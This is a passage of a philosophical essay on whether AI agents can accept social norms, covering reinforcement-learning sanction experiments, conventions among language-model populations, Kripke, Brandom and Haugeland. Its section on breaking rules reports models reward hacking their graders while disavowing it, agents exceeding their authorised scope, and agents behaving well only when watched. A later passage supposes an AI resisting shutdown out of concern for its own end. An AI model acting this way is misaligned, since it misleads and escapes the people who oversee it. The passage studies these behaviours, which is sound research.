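Before language models became the usual basis for agents, researchers studied conformity and enforcement in reinforcement learners, which are networks that start with random behaviour and adjust it to gain more reward. These networks are not trained on text about norms, so any norm-following must come from what happens in the experiment or from what the designers built in.

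Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, placed agents in a simulated field of red, green and blue berries. Berries of one colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers, so the agents do best if they all plant the same colour. But half of them get twice as much reward from red berries and half from green, and they all prefer eating to planting. They can briefly freeze one another with a beam.

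Every agent learns of every zap. From these it trains a classifier, a network that estimates the probability Ψ that the group would punish the behaviour in view. The designers then add a term to the agent's reward:

+α if it punishes and Ψ is at least 0.5,

−β if it punishes and Ψ is below 0.5,

0 if it doesn't punish.

Groups with this extra term concentrated more on a single colour and collected more reward, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. They zapped one another about as often as groups without it, so the improvement came from how they used the beam. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, which reinforced the pattern.

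The agents learned which behaviours to punish, but the designers supplied their motive for punishing. In a similar game about cleaning up pollution, the group's reward rose early and then fell when the researchers let the classifier keep learning. They suspect that once a behaviour dies out, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may stop identifying it as something the group disapproves of. They therefore froze the classifier after a fixed period, which helped to keep the norm stable, but a frozen classifier can't pick up later changes in what the group disapproves of.

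In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) set the norms themselves and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey them. They wanted to explain why societies have so many apparently pointless rules, such as bans on harmless foods. Eight agents gather berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 time steps after an agent eats one, the value of the berries it eats falls to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can't easily identify the cause.

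The experiment had three conditions:

- No rules: any agent that zaps another loses 20 points, and the target loses 35.
- Useful rule: an agent that eats a pink berry changes colour in the eyes of the others. Whoever zaps it while it is marked gains 15 points instead of losing 20.
- Useful rule and silly rule: eating one kind of harmless berry has the same social consequences as eating a pink one.

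Agents trained without rules never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. Agents trained with the useful rule did, and those trained with both the useful rule and the silly rule learned faster. In the middle of training, groups with both rules earned significantly more than groups with only the useful one. The silly rule led to more violations early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing them. Punishment then became reliable enough to teach all the agents which berries to avoid. When the researchers put single agents in an empty room with a marked agent, those that had trained with both rules punished it sooner.

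Ordinary self-interest can explain this behaviour. Eating the harmless forbidden berry earns 4 points, and a punishment costs 35, so an agent with a chance p of punishment can expect

4 − 35p.

This is negative only if p is above about 0.11. If punishment were less likely, an agent that cared only about reward would eat the berry. An agent also gains by punishing, since 15 points are worth nearly four berries. Misdirected punishment died out quickly in every condition, and fastest where there were no rules and so no reward for punishing anyone. The agents need only instrumental rationality to follow the rules and enforce them.

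Köster and colleagues' agents had to become good at punishing before they could learn to comply. Tomasello describes a different order in children, with norms influencing their behavior long before they enforce any. The difference is probably because a child joins a group whose adults already enforce the rules, while these agents all started as beginners.

Enforcing a norm can be weak evidence of accepting it in humans too. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that people tend to like what is familiar and dislike the unexpected, so they are friendlier to someone who behaves normally. A man who scowls at a stranger's odd behaviour may be surprised rather than judging that the stranger did wrong. If much human enforcement has such a simple cause, it would be unfair to conclude that AI agents lack normative rationality because some of theirs does too. The conclusion should depend on whether they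 are capable of more than these simple reactions.

### Conventions among language models

Language models, unlike reinforcement learners, begin with a great deal of human culture. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of them would also form conventions of their own. In each interaction, the experimenters drew two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five interactions, but their instructions didn't mention the group.

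Groups built on each of the four models converged on a single letter, although two agents choosing at random would match only one time in ten. For three of the models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, even though two agents who had met were unlikely to meet again.

In a version with only two letters, the experimenters could follow how this happened. In one set of data, agents that matched in their first interaction kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and those that did not match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. The agents showed no preference for either letter at the start, but by their third interaction they had begun to favour one, and groups tended to settle on it. Developers who tested such agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not have found this bias.

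A small number of agents that always used the other letter could overturn an established convention once there were enough of them. It took more of them when the convention was the letter that groups tended to favour anyway.

The letters were conventions rather than social norms, because both agents lost points for a mismatch but neither held the other to the established letter. The experimenters also asked each model to predict a player's next move as an outside observer, then counted the prediction as the model's own move, so predicting the established letter was the same act as conforming to it. This fits Leibo and colleagues' theory that people and models act by completing patterns, and it shows that agents can maintain a convention without intending to. All four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so current models may converge at a different speed or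 have different biases.

Other studies added punishment. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites Warnakulasuriya and colleagues (2025) on how different punishment strategies promote cooperation among language-model agents, and Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), who found that such agents can develop metanorms, which require members to punish anyone who fails to punish a breach. Under a metanorm, agents in the astronomy club would also criticize an agent that failed to criticize another's six-hour booking.

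According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the agents in Horiguchi's study formed metanorms purely by talking to one another. This looks more like a group's norm than agreement on a letter does. But the study also took account of traits called vengefulness and boldness, so an agent's readiness to punish may come more from its assigned character than from any standard it holds. The models' training data also includes many stories in which people blame a bystander for doing nothing, and the agents may be reproducing that pattern.

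*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating convergence in behaviour as proof that a norm has emerged. Bicchieri's account distinguishes empirical from normative expectations, and the paper proposes to make both observable in agents and to remove the mechanisms behind them one at a time.

In the astronomy club, an experimenter could delete all messages of praise and criticism but leave the record of bookings. If the agents still keep to three hours, they may be following what others do. If they start booking six, the praise and criticism were probably limiting their bookings. The experimenter would then restore the messages and hide the bookings. Comparing the results would show which kind of information supports the agents' conformity, but not whether they consider the criticism justified.

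### Tests from developmental psychology

Most research on culture among AI agents examines how they create it. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) argue that it is just as important to study how an agent could enter an existing culture, as a child does. They draw on the work of Tomasello and of the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who studied how adults help children through routine interactions and gradually withdraw the help.

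Their software generates simple grid worlds in which an agent deals with a scripted partner. In one test, the partner points to the object the agent needs, and the experimenter checks whether the agent still understands pointing in a new setting. Another recreates an experiment on role reversal. The agent learns one part of a joint task and must then take over its partner's part, much as toddlers held out the basket after an adult had done so. Experimenters can also vary how much help the partner gives during training. The software works with reinforcement learners and language models.

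A scripted partner makes the tests repeatable but limits what they reveal about shared intentionality. An agent that swaps roles successfully has learned what both roles require, which is part of having a joint goal. Swapping roles doesn't show that the agent is committed to its partner, because a scripted partner can't feel let down and ask for an explanation.

Common ground would need a separate test. For example, an experimenter could tell two agents separately that their meeting has moved to Sunday, and tell another pair in a shared conversation. All four agents would know about the change, but only those in the second pair would know that their partner had also been told. An agent that understands this difference should check with its partner in the first case but not in the second.

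### Knowing a rule and breaking it

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models had been cheating on its programming and research tasks. Instead of solving a problem, a model would sometimes exploit a fault in the code that scored its work, which researchers call reward hacking. The models seemed to understand what people wanted, since they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

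These models could predict the norm against cheating, yet they broke it. One explanation is that training had rewarded undetected cheating, as with the allotment agent that took extra water when the inspector was away. Another is that the models consider the norm when asked about cheating but overlook it during a difficult programming task. An experimenter could test these explanations by asking the model halfway through a task whether its method is legitimate. A model that had overlooked the norm should then change its method, while one that had learned to cheat might admit the problem and carry on.

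A breach can be harder to interpret when an agent oversteps its authorised scope, the limits its developer or owner places on what it may do. Suppose an owner authorises her agent only to read her calendar, and it also cancels a meeting. The agent may have misjudged its limits, or it may have known the rule and broken it anyway.

Large numbers of AI agents have also coordinated against their instructions. So, like the three burglars who agreed to beat up any witness, AI agents can act jointly without respecting wider norms.

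People often break norms they accept, so a breach doesn't prove that an agent rejects the norm. The translator who kept her partner's fee might lie awake over it and pay him the next morning. An experiment on acceptance therefore also has to examine what the agent does after the breach.

### What would count as evidence of acceptance

One approach is to measure how far an agent's compliance depends on external reward. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* treats this as a rough measure of intrinsic motivation, meaning motivation to follow a norm for its own sake. For the telescope, the measure could be

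D = P(keeps the limit | someone checks) − P(keeps the limit | nobody checks).

An agent that keeps to the limit 98 per cent of the time when someone checks and 60 per cent when nobody does has a D of 0.38. A D close to 0 would be better evidence of acceptance, but an agent that books three hours out of habit also has a D of 0. The experimenter has to change the rule to tell acceptance from habit.

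Suppose the club votes to cut the limit to two hours, and the agents have good reason to believe that nobody checks the bookings. In a second version of the experiment there is no vote. One member secretly changes the notice to two hours, and the agents can see from the minutes that the club never decided this. Four kinds of agent would then behave as follows:

| Agent | The club votes for two hours | One member changes the notice |
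|---|---|---|
| Acts from habit | Books three | Books three |
| Seeks approval | Books as many as its owner can use | Books as many as its owner can use |
| Obeys any notice | Books two | Books two |
| Accepts the club's rules | Books two | Books three and reports the notice |

The second version matters because accepting a group's norms includes recognising who may change them. An agent that obeyed any notice would pass the first version without caring about the club.

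The experimenter would need many trials. An agent that broke the limit one week in seven would still have a chance of

(6/7)^20 ≈ 0.05

of getting through twenty unobserved weeks without a breach. To rule out a breach rate of one in a hundred with the same confidence would take about 300 weeks. The agent must also not recognise the experiment as a test, or it may behave as though someone were checking.

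None of the experiments above includes this test. NormGym keeps each norm fixed. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped their agents from updating their idea of what the group disapproves of, and Ashery's agents changed their letter because they lost points if they kept the old one.

The second sign of acceptance is a willingness to object to a breach even when objecting could hurt the agent's owner. Suppose the agent sees that another member has broken the rule by booking six hours on the telescope. The long booking doesn't hurt the agent's owner, and nobody has told the agent to report breaches. That member also usually gives the owner his spare telescope time, and he will probably stop if the agent complains. An agent that objects anyway is acting against its owner's interest for the sake of the rule.

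The experimenter should include cases where an objection would be out of place. For example, the member may have permission for six hours because of an eclipse, or may have joined yesterday and not know the limit. An agent that objected just as strongly in these cases would be reacting to the number six. The agent should also object when its owner breaks the limit, since a standard that binds a "we" binds her too.

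The reinforcement learners don't meet this condition, because their designers rewarded them for punishing the right targets. An agent in the study by Köster and colleagues gained a net 15 points from a justified punishment. The metanorms that Horiguchi and colleagues studied are also inconclusive, because an agent may object only to avoid criticism for staying silent.

The third sign is making amends. The experimenter could give the agent a faulty calendar that leads it to book five hours, and let it find the error after the weekend, when nobody else has noticed. An agent that accepted the limit would tell the club, offer to give up two hours the following week and start checking the calendar. An apology alone would show little, since a language model can produce a good one without giving anything up. For comparison, another member could lose two hours to a storm. The agent might still offer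 help, but it shouldn't act as if it owes that member the hours.

The experiments described here gave agents no real opportunity to make amends. In Köster's simulation, an offender couldn't see the mark its offence had left on it, and punishment by another agent removed the mark. The offender had no way to return the berry or admit what it had done.

An agent that passed all three tests might still be imitating someone who accepts the rule. Imitation would be a less plausible explanation if the agent did well with unfamiliar norms, in situations unlike those it had read about, and when complying set back its other goals. But the tests would be much less informative if developers used them in training. An agent rewarded for complying when unobserved, objecting when that set back its other goals, and making repayment might have learned to accept norms, or it might have learned only the behavior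 that researchers treat as evidence of acceptance.

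## The objection that AI systems take part in no shared practices

The dispatchers at a removal firm have a rule that whoever promises a customer an arrival time must phone if the van will be late. The firm adds an AI agent that works alongside the dispatchers, planning routes, promising times and phoning customers. The agent learns that a van has broken down but doesn't phone Mr Okafor, who waits on the pavement with his furniture until dark. Ruth, a dispatcher, types, "You should have rung him." The agent replies that she is right and that it will phone next time.

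A critic can grant that the agent knows the rule, usually follows it and apologises well, but still deny that it accepts the rule. The argument runs:

1. Accepting a norm requires taking part in a practice whose members correct one another.
2. Taking part requires standing, so that members can hold one another to the norm, and stakes, so that it matters to each of them whether they meet it.
3. AI systems have neither standing nor stakes.
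4. So AI systems cannot accept norms.

The person who lives alone by a monastery's rule seems to be a counterexample to the first premise, because he accepts the rule though nobody corrects him. The critic can answer that he grew up among people who corrected him about other rules, and so learned what it is to get a rule wrong. An AI agent has only read about such corrections. Whether that difference matters depends on what taking part in a shared practice contributes, which critics disagree about.

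### Correctness and the community

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in a way that fits it. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains, he argued that if following a rule only meant interpreting it, any action could agree with the rule under some interpretation. Someone with a purely private standard also couldn't tell whether she was right or only seemed right to herself. Wittgenstein therefore connected rules with custom, training and agreement among people.

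In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem a mathematical form. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. All her answers so far fit addition, but they also fit another function, "quaddition", written ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57,

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. If she had meant quaddition by "plus" all along, she should have said 5. Neither her past sums nor her inclination to say 125 can settle whether she meant addition or quaddition. Her inclination shows what she will say, not what she ought to say, and people are also inclined to make mistakes. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about her alone settles what she meant. We say that she is adding because her answers generally agree with ours, and we correct her when they don't.

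Kripke's problem goes further than the fact that different objectives can produce the same training score. Developers might be able to tell which objective a network learned by examining it, but Kripke thinks that even complete knowledge of an isolated individual would not reveal what rule she follows.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can generate the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following it requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify one's performance. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) discusses Wittgenstein's thought experiment about a human who exists for only two minutes and spends them doing what a mathematician does when calculating. On the paper's reading, he isn't calculating, because no mathematical practice surrounds him. The paper acknowledges that this view is radical and controversial.

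The dispatch agent is in a different position, since people rely on its answers and complain when they are wrong. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models become participants in our "language games", Wittgenstein's term for the activities in which words have their use, to the extent that we include them, just as children grow into a language community. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) emphasises that an infant learns language by interacting with people with whom it shares a world, while a language model learns from the statistics of text. These claims are compatible, because people may include a model in their practices even if it acquired its abilities very differently from a child.

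Being corrected often is not enough for inclusion. Regular tuning corrects a piano but doesn't make it a musician. Unlike the piano, the agent can ask Ruth which calls her message refers to, apply her point to a case she didn't mention, or reply that the rule has an exception after ten at night. It can also correct her. But unless the surrounding software stores her message or the developers train on it, the agent may make the same mistake on Monday. And if the dispatchers dismiss the agent's corrections as they would a pop-up window, the correction isn't mutual. A model that users constantly correct therefore has at most a marginal place in the practice.

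*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) denies that machines need an existing community of speakers. Its agents learned by reinforcement to communicate in signals of their own. The paper argues that these signals meet the requirements for a language game because they have regular use, public criteria of correctness and a coordinated activity. On this view, the reward for the task supplies the practice. For example, two warehouse robots might come to use signal 3 for the left-hand shelf. If one sends 3 and the other goes right, both lose reward, so neither robot alone decides what is correct.

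But if both robots switched to signal 4 one morning and the box still arrived, the reward would not show a mistake, because it measures only whether they complete the task. Ruth's complaint, by contrast, would still be justified even if Mr Okafor had gone out for the day and never noticed that the van was late.

Kripke's version of the objection doesn't rule out AI in principle. He thought we could say that even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, follows rules, and that in saying so we take him into our community and apply our criteria to him. People could do the same for an AI agent whose answers agree with theirs, and if they don't, they could start. But that would establish only that the agent follows the rule, not that it accepts the rule, since someone can follow a rule without accepting it, as the tourist at the woodpile does.

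### Commitments and keeping score

The philosopher Robert Brandom expects more of participants. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he treats an assertion as a commitment by the speaker, and says that speakers keep score of what they and others are committed and entitled to. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives simple examples. Someone who claims that a figure is rectangular must be able to justify the claim, and is also committed to the claim that the figure is polygonal. Someone who sees a colourful sunrise is entitled to predict a storm, but may lose that entitlement if the barometer is rising.

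When the agent tells Mr Okafor that the van will arrive at ten, Ruth could keep score as follows:

| Event | What the agent is committed to | Whether it is entitled to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It promises ten o'clock | The van's arriving at ten, and a call if it won't | Yes, if it has checked where the van is |
| The driver reports a breakdown | The same | No longer |
| It phones and offers two o'clock | The van's arriving at two, and a call if it won't | Yes, if another van is free |

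If the agent had phoned, its commitments would again have matched its entitlements. Because it said nothing, it remained committed to a claim it was no longer entitled to make, and Ruth rebukes it for this.

An agent could also keep this score for itself and for Ruth. If she promised one van to two customers, the agent might notice and object. An experimenter could mention the breakdown in passing and see whether the agent withdraws its own promise without prompting. This scorekeeping requires skill at tracking what follows from what, and nothing in Brandom's account so far implies that only humans can have that skill.

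Brandom's theory explains meaning through inference, but the version he adopts can also include perceptual experience, such as seeing the sunrise. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that models trained only on text may fit a more extreme version, which leaves perception out, while models that also process images could fit Brandom's own. This possible limitation would therefore count only against text-only models.

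It is less clear who undertakes the commitment. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to explain what is wrong with a model's text overstating the evidence. Readers draw further conclusions from the claim, and the speaker never has to answer for those conclusions. Suppose the agent tells Mr Okafor, without asking for measurements, that his piano will certainly fit up the stairs. He therefore turns away a firm with a crane, and the piano gets stuck on the landing.

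Ruth might say that the agent broke its word, or that the system got it wrong and the firm owes Mr Okafor an apology. On Brandom's account, speakers undertake a commitment by doing something that entitles others to attribute it to them, so looking inside the machine isn't enough to decide between Ruth's two responses. A firm that prints "Our assistant can make mistakes" under every message is trying to stop customers from attributing the commitment to anyone.

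Brandom's version of the objection therefore also describes an arrangement that could change, but goodwill alone would not change it. The agent would have to keep score reliably, and people would need a way to hold it to its commitments.

### Whether the standard matters to the machine

A bored dispatcher could keep perfect score without caring whether anyone phones Mr Okafor. The philosopher John Haugeland thought all computers were similarly indifferent. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, summarises his view as "computers don't give a damn". In his view, they have no sense of self that guilt, shame or embarrassment could diminish.

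Haugeland concluded from this that a translator who doesn't understand why an incident is embarrassing can't properly translate a story about it. Language models cast doubt on this conclusion, since they predict what people find appropriate more accurately than most individuals do, and nobody has shown that they can be embarrassed. But their accuracy doesn't answer his point about caring, since predicting a norm doesn't require caring about it.

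In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland distinguishes two kinds of responsibility in science. Ordinary responsibility means caring whether theory and observation agree and working to resolve any conflict. When this work keeps failing, scientists need a deeper responsibility, which means facing the possibility that they must give up the whole theory.

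Ruth shows ordinary responsibility when she investigates why the vans run late. If she had built her reputation on keeping promises of exact delivery times, she would need the deeper kind of responsibility to conclude, after years of apologies, that the office should stop making them. The agent could make the same recommendation after analysing the delivery records, but it would have no such reputation to give up.

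Haugeland also argues that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a machine must execute whatever program has the highest priority. He rejects as "absurd, and even vile" the suggestion that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule.

Haugeland's own discussion of John Searle's Chinese room weakens this argument. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following instructions in English, and Searle concludes that no such system understands Chinese. Haugeland objects that the man is only the processor, and the question was whether the whole system could understand. By the same reasoning, the fact that a processor can't refuse an instruction doesn't show that an AI agent running on it can't. AI agents do decline some requests. They may do so only because training made refusal likely, but Haugeland's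 point about processors doesn't establish that. He says he is "quite confident" that computational machines can't take responsibility, which falls short of a proof.

A grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life or keep a promise, and we might blame one who failed to do so. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) discusses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and asks a related question, whether a machine's horizons could widen to include this kind of injury and benefit. The dispatch agent's horizons are already wider than Deep Blue's, since its decisions can leave Mr Okafor on the pavement. He therefore has a stake in what the agent does, but that doesn't mean the agent has one too.

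Having something to lose is also different from caring about a rule. On her last day before retirement, Ruth phones a customer because the rule still matters to her, although nobody could punish her for not calling. An agent that loses access to the telephone for a day after every missed call has something to lose, but it may care only about the telephone. Chai and Railton point out that AI agents can suffer setbacks in pursuing their goals, so limits on their resources or freedom of action can work as punishment and teach them. Such limits give agents something to lose, but Haugeland's objection is about caring.

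In Tomasello's account of human evolution, dependence on partners produced both kinds. The dispatch agent needs electricity and a contract with the firm, but it doesn't need Ruth to choose it as a partner. The firm could change this by letting the dispatchers decide each morning whether to work with the agent, and by training it to value the jobs they share. The agent would then have a reason to be a good partner. But the dispatchers' choices, like the allotment inspections, might reward an agent that behaved well only when they could see it.

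An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) gives a more hopeful reply to Haugeland. It argues that we might in time make computers "give a damn" by strengthening their capacity to heed finitude, time and a complex world. An agent that cared about its own end would have something at stake, but it would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Chai and Railton list plans for self-protection among the risks of AI agents. Developers who wanted an agent to care about phoning customers would therefore do better to instil that concern directly than to make it fear for its existence.

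Haugeland's version of the objection counts against present systems, because no experiment has shown that any of them cares about a norm for its own sake. It would rule out AI in principle only if computation could not produce caring, and he gives no convincing argument that it couldn't.

### Who answers for Friday

Suppose the firm replaces the agent's language model with a newer one over the weekend, but the agent keeps its name, telephone number and records. When Mr Okafor rings on Monday, it reads Friday's log and says, "I'm sorry I didn't call you." He might wonder whether the speaker has anything to apologise for.

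Blame, penalties and reputation seem to require an individual that lasts from the offence to the response. In this case the individual could be the model, which may have copies working in a thousand other offices. It could be Friday's run of the model, which is over. Or it could be the whole agent, including its records and tools, which still exists but now runs a different model. Chai and Railton describe a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, whose driving program runs partly in the cloud. Other AI systems use several agents within one process, and companies continually update or replace them.

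*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* quotes John Locke's definition of a person as a being that can consider itself "the same thinking thing in different times and places". Locke also treated "person" as a term for assigning actions and their merit, so his definition bears directly on blame. The new model learns what happened on Friday from a log, as a new employee might from her predecessor's notes.

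The paper discusses a further requirement, self-location, which means knowing that certain facts apply to oneself. A system might know that certain systems should send their users regular updates but never send any because it does not know that it is one of them. Similarly, the dispatch agent might be able to recite the rule about phoning without recognising that it is a dispatcher.

Even when a system was clearly capable of following a norm, it can be unclear what could answer for the breach later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes H. L. A. Hart's capacity-responsibility, which involves understanding what the relevant norms require, reasoning from them about what to do, and controlling one's conduct to match. An agent could have all these capacities when it breaches a norm and no longer exist a few days later.

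The same problem affects reputation as an incentive. Suppose breaking a promise saves an agent effort worth 30 points, while a bad reputation would later cost it 100. If s is the chance that the same agent will still be at work when its reputation matters, it has a reason to keep the promise only when

100 × s > 30,

so s must be above 0.3. Frequent replacement could push s below that level. Copying can have the opposite effect, however. If a thousand offices use the same model and share their complaints, one broken promise could cost the model work in all of them, whereas a human dispatcher who lets a customer down in one town may find a job in the next.

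Chai and Railton compare AI agents to companies, which can answer for their acts without a unified mind. A corporation can outlive all its members and own property that none of them owns. A removal firm still owes its debts after every employee has left, because the law attaches the debts to a registered body with assets.

Lawmakers could do something similar for AI agents by giving each one a registration number, a record of its promises and a compensation fund, all of which would pass from one model to the next. Mr Okafor could then claim compensation no matter which model answered the telephone. Chai and Railton don't propose this scheme, but they say that integrating AI agents into the law will require reliable ways of identifying them. For the near future, they expect responsibility to lie with the producer or the user. Responsibility is harder to assign when neither seems to be at fault,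 for example when a self-driving car met every safety standard and its human co-pilot took due care.

The scheme's fund would presumably belong to the agent's owner, so a fine would hurt the owner rather than the agent. An owner might also let one agent run up claims, close it down and register another, as people sometimes do with shell companies. Even if the scheme ensured that somebody paid Mr Okafor, it would not show that the agent thought it had done wrong.

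The example of a human employee suggests a better reply to the problem of identity. On her first morning at the firm, a new dispatcher can tell Mr Okafor, "I'm sorry, we should have rung you." She had nothing to do with what happened on Friday, but she answers for it because she now belongs to the "we" that made the promise. If an AI agent could belong to the firm in the same sense, it could still answer for the promise after its model was changed. The lack of a lasting individual therefore does not rule this out in principle, and firms and lawmakers could largely remedy that lack. But the reply assumes that the agent can be a member of the firm, which critics of human–machine collaboration deny.

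### Colleagues who belong to the employer

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson ask in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) whether a person and an AI system can collaborate at all. In their view, collaboration assumes that the parties have similar status, or at least behave as if they did. The parties must be capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. Evans, Robbins and Bryson propose calling the machine's position heteronomy, meaning that it is subject to someone else's ends. The machine may choose its means with considerable independence, but at least one human always chooses the ends.

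That human's interests may differ from those of the person working with the machine. The dispatch agent may also record how long Ruth spends on each call for her employer. A human colleague might agree to keep quiet about a long conversation with a distressed customer, or join Ruth in complaining about the monitoring. The agent does what the employer has set it up to do. Evans, Robbins and Bryson describe workplace AI as "primarily an extension of capital, not of labor", and think that calling it a co-worker conceals this.

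Employers also set many of Ruth's ends, so working towards someone else's goals doesn't by itself rule out collaboration. But Ruth took the job for her own reasons, and she can refuse an order or resign. People could address the two parts of the inequality separately. A dispatchers' cooperative could own the agent and decide what it records, which would remove the conflict of interest. This would not give the agent ends of its own, because present systems lack them whoever the owner is.

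People can also give machines a great deal of power without treating them as partners. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) describes experienced developers watching in horror as ordinary users hand over their passwords and credit cards to systems that nobody has validated. Relying on these systems doesn't amount to holding them to any standard.

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social interactions, rather than a property that an individual system has more or less of. They also argue that agency is inseparable from accountability. They cite a study in which some people who talked to chatbots came to regard them as agents and others did not. On this view, researchers should ask under what conditions people start treating something as an agent that can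 answer for its actions. Timaite and Castelle call this treatment "social licensing".

Their argument supports the critic's claim that AI systems lack standing, but it also suggests that a community could give them standing. It gives a reason for caution too, because companies can benefit from talk of agents. If the removal firm can persuade Mr Okafor that "the agent" let him down, he may stop blaming the firm. Giving an AI system standing would therefore have to make it answerable to him while keeping the firm answerable as well.

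A community can decide whom to hold to its norms, but that decision alone doesn't enable anyone to accept them. Accepting a norm requires the ability to recognise a justified complaint and act on it. A kettle would lack this ability even if the dispatchers voted to treat it as a colleague.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans suggest another way to understand a model's part in a practice. On their view, when the agent tells Ruth that she should have rung a customer, it may be passing on what thousands of people have written about keeping customers informed, much as a book of etiquette passes on rules about manners. Readers use such a book to correct one another, but nobody thinks the book itself accepts the rules.

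This explains why a model could contain so much of a practice without belonging to it. But the authors say that we should not view large models "primarily" as agents, so systems built on them could also act as agents. Their view therefore doesn't exclude AI from shared practices in principle, though it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a present system is more than a technology.

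### Joining before being able to answer

Requiring partners to have similar status would exclude many humans too. A father and his two-year-old can tidy up toys together, though only the father could explain what they are doing or be blamed for giving up. In *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, Strasser (2024) models interaction between humans and machines on joint action between adults and children. She thinks that philosophers describe ideal cases that are rare in everyday life, and that joint action doesn't require equal abilities.

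Strasser uses "quasi-social" for interactions that fall between tool use and full social interaction. In her account, an asymmetric joint action combines minimal agency with minimal coordination. To coordinate, a partner must be able to anticipate what the other will do next, which may not require explicit reasoning about beliefs. The partners also exchange social information, and there must be a minimal sense of commitment, which can be just one part of an ordinary commitment, such as an expectation about the other partner or a motivation to do one's share.

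In the most minimal case, only the human has this sense of commitment. Ruth expects the agent to check the traffic and feels that she should send it the drivers' reports in time, while the agent neither expects nor feels anything. Strasser would still count their work as a joint action. If she is right, a system can take part without the standing and stakes that the objection requires. But it could also take part without having any attitude to the norms of the practice, so her account weakens the claim that AI systems take part in no shared practices without showing that they accept any norms.

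Conradie, Kempt and colleagues (2025) similarly argue, in *Collectives in cases of human-machine interaction*, that humans and machines can form a morally relevant collective if their interaction is rich enough, even if the machines bear no responsibility. On this view, Ruth and the agent could be jointly involved in what happened to Mr Okafor, but only humans would be responsible for it.

Some evidence suggests that people bring expectations about partners to their work with AI. *Human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which people carried out a decision-making task with various AI partners. They preferred partners that respected their intentions and let them contribute meaningfully, and an agent's objective productivity did not strongly predict their preferences. They disliked falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it, which the researchers think may reflect a wish to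 lead, so they may not have wanted the AI as an equal. Their preference for considerate partners also doesn't show that they thought the AI owed them consideration.

Firms could design work so that more of the correction between people and AI agents is mutual. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* recommends checking that each collaborator can monitor the other's actions well, because actions that are right individually can be wrong in combination. For example, Ruth might send the last free van to a customer in difficulty while the agent, just as reasonably, promises it to Mr Okafor. If each could see and challenge the other's decisions, they could prevent the clash. The dispatchers would also have to take the agent's challenges seriously, which no design can guarantee.

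Children are the best counterexample to the claim that someone must have full standing in a practice before taking part in it. Babies join in games with adults, and adults say "We don't throw food" to toddlers who are too young to be held responsible for throwing it. If children had to be accountable before they could join a practice, they could never learn to be accountable by taking part in one. Anyone who raises the objection therefore has to allow for apprentices, who take part with other people's help and answer for more of what they do as they become able to.

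An AI agent might be an apprentice of this kind. Chai and Railton suggest that the "upbringing" of AI agents deserves as much attention as the upbringing of humans, and that agents can't learn to solve problems ethically without relevant experience. At the removal firm, the dispatchers could start by checking every promise the agent makes. Later they could let it promise times on its own, expect it to explain any late van, and allow it to object when they break the rule themselves.

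The comparison between AI systems and children has limits. A toddler needs her parents and minds when they are cross with her, so she has something at stake long before she can be held responsible for what she does. Chai and Railton report that from the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures begin to resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair. Adults treat a toddler as a partner partly because they expect her to become one. A model whose parameters stay fixed will not develop in this way just because people include and correct it.
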